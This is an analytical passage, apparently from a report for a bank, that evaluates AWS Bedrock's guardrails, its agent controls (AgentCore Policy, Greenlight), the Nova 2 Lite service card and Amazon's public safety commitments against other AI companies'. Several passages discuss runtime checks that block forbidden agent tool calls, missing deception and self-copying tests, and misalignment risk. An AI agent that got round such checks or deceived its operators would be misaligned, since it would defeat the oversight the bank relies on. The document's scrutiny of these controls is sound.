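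AWS later narrowed the claim in *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, applying the 99% figure to "unambiguous translations" into logic. If one answer in ten were ambiguous, the figure would not cover 1,000 of the 10,000 answers. Yet in June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* still advertised "up to 99% accuracy".

The 99.9% comes from SiliconANGLE's article on Deo, which stated, in the reporter's words, that Bedrock flags an answer for human review if the verifier cannot reach 99.9% confidence. This does not match AWS's guide, which explains that the customer sets the confidence threshold, anywhere from 0 to 1, and that confidence measures how many of the translating models produced the same interpretation. With a handful of models, 99.9% would mean that they all agreed, and they could all be wrong. Bedrock also does not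 send doubtful answers to a person unless the customer arranges it. The 99.9% is therefore at most one possible setting for agreement between translations, whereas the 99% is a claim about accuracy.

There is little independent evidence on how well the filters work. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from safety rules in many fields, tested Bedrock Guardrails and other products. Bedrock's results varied widely across categories of rules, so even a well-measured average might not predict how the filters would perform on a bank's conversations. The results neither confirm nor refute the 99% claim, which concerns a different feature.

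### When the assistant can act

An agent is an AI system that carries out multistep tasks, usually by calling other software, known as tools. If the bank lets its assistant issue refunds as well as discuss them, the assistant can pay out money by mistake.

Deo conceded to SiliconANGLE in July 2025 that AWS's records of agents were only a start and that "agent evaluation, lineage tracing, rollback tools" were missing. Evaluation tests how well an agent works, lineage tracing shows which steps led to a result, and rollback undoes those steps. He compared the combination to Git, which programmers use to record and reverse changes to code.

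AWS has since delivered much of the first two. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (AWS, December 2025) announced previews of two tools, Evaluations and Policy, for AgentCore, the company's service for building and running agents. Evaluations became generally available on 31 March 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* on the personal website josenobile.pages.dev. AgentCore also has a tracing feature, Observability. None of these is a general tool for undoing an agent's actions. If the agent pays a refund to the wrong person, a record of its steps helps the bank explain the mistake but does not recover the money.

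Policy is meant instead to stop forbidden actions before they happen. It runs outside the agent and checks each request to use a tool, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The bank could allow refunds of up to $50 and refuse anything larger, whatever the agent had concluded. By default Policy denies any request that no rule permits, and since June 2026 customers have been able to apply Guardrails' filters at the same checkpoint, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). AWS has also added limits on how fast an agent can use tools and models, according to its *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

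On 1 December 2026 AWS previewed a more ambitious product, Greenlight. In a speech reported in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Garman argued for it by saying that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps would finish correctly only about 35% of the time. The result is nearer 37%, and it assumes that the errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes would do better, but Garman is right that small error rates compound over many steps.

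Greenlight turns a company's written rules into logic and blocks tool calls that break them. Its main advance over Policy is examining sequences of actions before the rules take effect. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email could leak those records, though neither permission looks alarming alone. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, described the results as "unbreakable rules" that companies need to test only once.

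Two analysts quoted in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, were more careful. Frank Dickson of Dickson Research praised Greenlight for checking the rules themselves, but pointed out that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, not that it is right. The proof also relies on tools returning accurate results. If an identity check wrongly reports that a customer is verified, Greenlight will proceed on that basis. Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech noted that a refund limit is easy to enforce, but a person must interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

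Greenlight therefore solves only part of the problem in Garman's example. It can stop an agent from doing something the bank has forbidden, but it won't stop the agent from sending a permitted $40 refund to the wrong customer unless the bank has written a rule that ties each refund to the account that paid the fee.

Bedrock Gateway, announced the same day, mainly controls cost. Administrators can decide which models each group of employees may use and how much the group may spend, according to Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*. The bank could also use it to keep staff from using models whose data-retention terms the bank dislikes, but Bedrock Gateway does not check whether answers are correct.

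### What the bank still has to do

AWS builds and runs the filters, the solver and the checkpoint for agents. The bank has to decide what counts as a bad answer, write that down precisely enough for software to apply it, and choose what happens when a check fails. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" with this work. The bank will probably have to pay for some of that help or take its own experts away from other jobs.

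The bank also has to test the filters repeatedly. AWS updates the models behind Guardrails automatically, so a result from March may not hold in June. Random conversations make a poor test, because if 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain only about 20 errors. The bank should collect several hundred answers that its staff know to be wrong and at least as many that they know to be right, then count misses and false alarms separately. Even if the filters catch all of 100 representative errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

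## How to judge Amazon's documentation and public commitments against other companies'

The bank has to choose a model before it can test an assistant, and it bases that choice partly on what the seller publishes. AWS launched its AI Service Cards at the end of 2022 to provide such information. When it released cards for its first Nova models in December 2024, AWS (2024) described them as "a single place" for this kind of information.

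### The card for Nova 2 Lite

Nova 2 Lite is a natural candidate for the bank because AWS's Bedrock user guide page, *Nova 2 Lite*, lists customer support among the model's uses. AWS's service card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, covers the version that was current on 2 December 2025.

The card is most useful for explaining the model's limits. AWS did not design Nova 2 Lite to give specialised advice on medicine, law or finance, so the bank's assistant can quote an overdraft fee but shouldn't tell anyone whether to take out a loan. The model handles more than 200 languages, but AWS optimised it for 15 and intends its built-in safety filters for those only. Polish isn't among them, so a bank with many Polish customers would need to run its own tests. AWS also charges for the model's reasoning steps but hides them, which matters if the bank has to explain a mistake to an auditor.

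AWS reports that Nova 2 Lite responded safely to more than 98% of 6,400 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, more than 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts, and 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that invited bias. That last result means about 59 unsafe answers. AWS keeps the prompts private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. A model that refused every prompt would score 100% on all three, and AWS doesn't report how often Nova 2 Lite refuses harmless questions.

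None of these figures measures how often the model gets a fee right. AWS says only that its models "perform well" on general knowledge, given the limits of the technology. It explains its robustness test, which is a good one because the model gets credit for a question only if it also answers every rewording correctly. But AWS leaves out the score, which the bank would want because its customers ask about overdrafts in many different ways.

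In the privacy section, AWS still states that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts, but this is no longer true of every model on the service.

### A weapons finding that the card leaves out

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AWS writes that it sees "no indications" that Nova 2 Lite gives people more access to information than web searches, scientific articles and paid experts do. Amazon's own researchers, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), report a more worrying result in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological part, where the model improved the scientific and technical side of attack planning. The firm still judged the model to be below Amazon's overall danger threshold,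 and Amazon responded to the radiological finding by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

The two statements may be compatible, because help with planning is not quite the same as access to information, and AWS may have been describing the model with the extra filters in place. But a buyer who trusted the card as a single place to look for such findings would never learn of this one. The paper is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks after the model's launch, and does not give the size of the uplift.

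### What a lab's system card adds

AI labs usually release a new model with a system card, which reports the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about a week before Nova 2 Lite appeared. It includes results for wrongful refusals of harmless requests, attacks that hide instructions in documents, and deceptive behaviour by the model. AWS's card for Nova 2 Lite has no results for any of these.

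The fairer comparison on dangerous abilities is with the paper by Krishna and colleagues, which they call a "system-card-style disclosure". It is nine pages long and has no test for deception. A bank might reasonably care less about that missing test than about fees, but deception matters more once an assistant can issue refunds and report on its own work.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

AWS, like Anthropic, is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether a company has AI policies, makes someone responsible for them, assesses risks and corrects problems, but only for the services listed on the certificate. They do not certify that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe, so a company could follow its procedures and still sell a model that misreads fee schedules. The bank should check that AWS's certificate is current and lists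 Bedrock, and then treat it as evidence of orderly management.

### What Amazon promised the White House

Amazon made the White House commitments in July 2023 alongside Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using public evidence up to 31 December 2024.

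| Commitment | Indicators Amazon met | What the researchers did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming: probe models for harmful behaviour | 1 of 3 | Testing by outsiders; coverage of all the named risks |
| Share information about risks | 3 of 4 | Non-public sharing with government |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 1 of 3 | A programme against insider threats; access limited to staff who need it |
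| Encourage outsiders to report weaknesses | 1 of 2 | New bounties, contests or prizes |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | Nothing missing |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and safety | 6 of 7 | Results of adversarial testing |
| Research risks to society | 3 of 4 | Trust and safety teams with real power |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | Non-commercial support for such research; help for citizens to understand AI |

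Amazon scored 20 out of 30, or 66.7%, level with Meta. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, and the mean was 53.3%. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Because the scoring left so much room for judgement, Amazon's gap of two indicators behind Microsoft means little, though its gap of five behind OpenAI is harder to dismiss.

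A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that Amazon did nothing. They used only what companies had published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The commitment on public reporting did, and Amazon had promised to publish the results of its adversarial testing, so the zero for that testing is the most serious of the ten. Amazon's report on the first Nova models described the testing but left out the results.

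Amazon earned some of its points easily. It got two of its points for sharing information by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it joined in May 2024, and the researchers did not need to see what it had shared there. It also got the point for marking audio because Nova produced no audio. Amazon now advertises real-time voice conversations with the Nova 2 family, so to earn that point again it would have to show that it marks AI-generated speech.

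OpenAI scored highest but missed the indicators for reporting a model's limitations and its appropriate uses, which matter a good deal to an ordinary buyer. Amazon met both with its service cards.

The study's average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but gets full marks in a chart. Amazon's score is 33% either way.

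### Which models the promises covered

The July 2023 text limited the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. A company using Titan or Claude 2 on Bedrock that month therefore gained nothing from the promises about particular models. Amazon had not committed to outside testing of Titan, for instance. Yet Amazon cited the commitments to its customers that month as part of its case for responsible AI. Amazon had made the commitments, but a customer could easily have assumed that they covered the models on sale.

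It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or changes as newer models are released. Many ordinary models now outperform GPT-4 as it was in July 2023, so the first reading would bring them into scope. Under the second, an Amazon model counts only when it beats every other company's. The White House used better wording for the companies that signed in September, whose promises covered any model more powerful than their own best one. Wang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by judging each company on its flagship model, though this may have held Amazon to a stricter standard than the text it signed.

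The White House also set up no way to monitor the commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

### Amazon's limits on dangerous models

Amazon has since written more specific rules. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published for the Paris AI summit in 2025, Amazon set three thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

- guide a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
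- help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation;
- replace human researchers in developing AI models that pose severe risks.

Amazon promises that if tests show a model has crossed a threshold, it will not release the model until it has put adequate safeguards in place. Senior executives review the evidence and make the decision, and the framework gives no outsider a veto. The framework restricts only public release, so Amazon could keep developing such a model or use it internally.

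The framework covers some of the practices for which Amazon lost points in the White House scores. Amazon describes monitoring staff for insider threats and restricting access to model systems, and the Nova 2 Lite card mentions outside red-teaming. A new count would probably give Amazon a few more points. But Wang and colleagues also found no sign that Amazon tested whether its models could copy themselves, and the 2026 paper on Nova 2 Lite reports no such test.

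That paper does suggest that the model is far from the second threshold. With guidance, Nova 2 Lite solved six of 40 hacking challenges (15%), twice the share its predecessors solved. For the third threshold, Krishna and colleagues describe the model's work on three research tasks but give no scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the model did not cross this threshold. However, METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, and it had earlier given Amazon feedback on the framework. Krishna and colleagues claim in the introduction that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, which goes further than METR's printed statement.

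### Newer scorecards

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' rules for severe risks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, which was the median. Its lowest score was 11%, for identifying risks. No company did well. Anthropic led with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, though a company that copied the best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Anthropic has since replaced the version that the researchers scored.

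The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not cover Amazon. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose nine companies mainly for how capable their models are, so Amazon's absence is not a poor rating.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Written safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
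| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the last two columns) | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |

The labs' better grades do not guarantee that they will keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Amazon's promise on release has not really been tested yet, because the company has not reported a model that crossed a threshold.

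Amazon is about as open as the AI labs about how it builds its models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies averaged about 41 out of 100, and Amazon was in a middle group with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that averaged 36. IBM, which also sells to businesses, scored 95, so selling to businesses doesn't justify secrecy. Amazon, Google and OpenAI all failed to score on basic facts such as model size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

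Amazon publishes a summary of the data used to train Nova 2 Lite, which the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed in August 2026. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives the summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, and criticises Amazon for not listing the large public datasets it used. The section on user data scored lowest for transparency, at 45%. This doesn't contradict the promise that Bedrock prompts aren't used to train models, but a bank relying on that promise would want this section to be the clearest.

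### How far outsiders can look

The biggest difference between Amazon and the leading labs is now in outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Amazon did not take part, though this doesn't mean that it refused.

Anthropic has gone further by publishing long risk reports and letting METR review the part of its February report on AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differ. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and covered the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

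METR's assessment of Nova 2 Lite, by contrast, is a single paragraph in Amazon's own paper. But Anthropic has more to explain because its models are far more capable.

### Assurances for customers and for everyone else

Amazon's documents, like Deo's interviews, mostly address the concerns of cloud customers. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS promises to protect customers, without a financial cap, against copyright claims over the model's output. This is much more generous than the standard contract, which limits damages for misused data. But OpenAI and Anthropic also offer business customers protection against copyright claims, and Anthropic, like Amazon, promises not to train its models on customers' data.

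Amazon addresses severe risks only for models it develops itself. Its framework covers only those models, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report under a G7 scheme for AI developers, also focuses on Nova. The Bedrock models with the most dangerous abilities come from other companies. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute, while Nova 2 Lite completed six practice challenges with help. If the bank chooses Claude, it has to read Anthropic's documents as well as Amazon's.

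The two kinds of assurance can also conflict. Anthropic's safety checks on Fable 5 clashed with Bedrock customers' wish for confidentiality, though both concerns were reasonable. For an assistant that answers questions about overdrafts, the bank can probably avoid the conflict by choosing a less powerful model without those checks.
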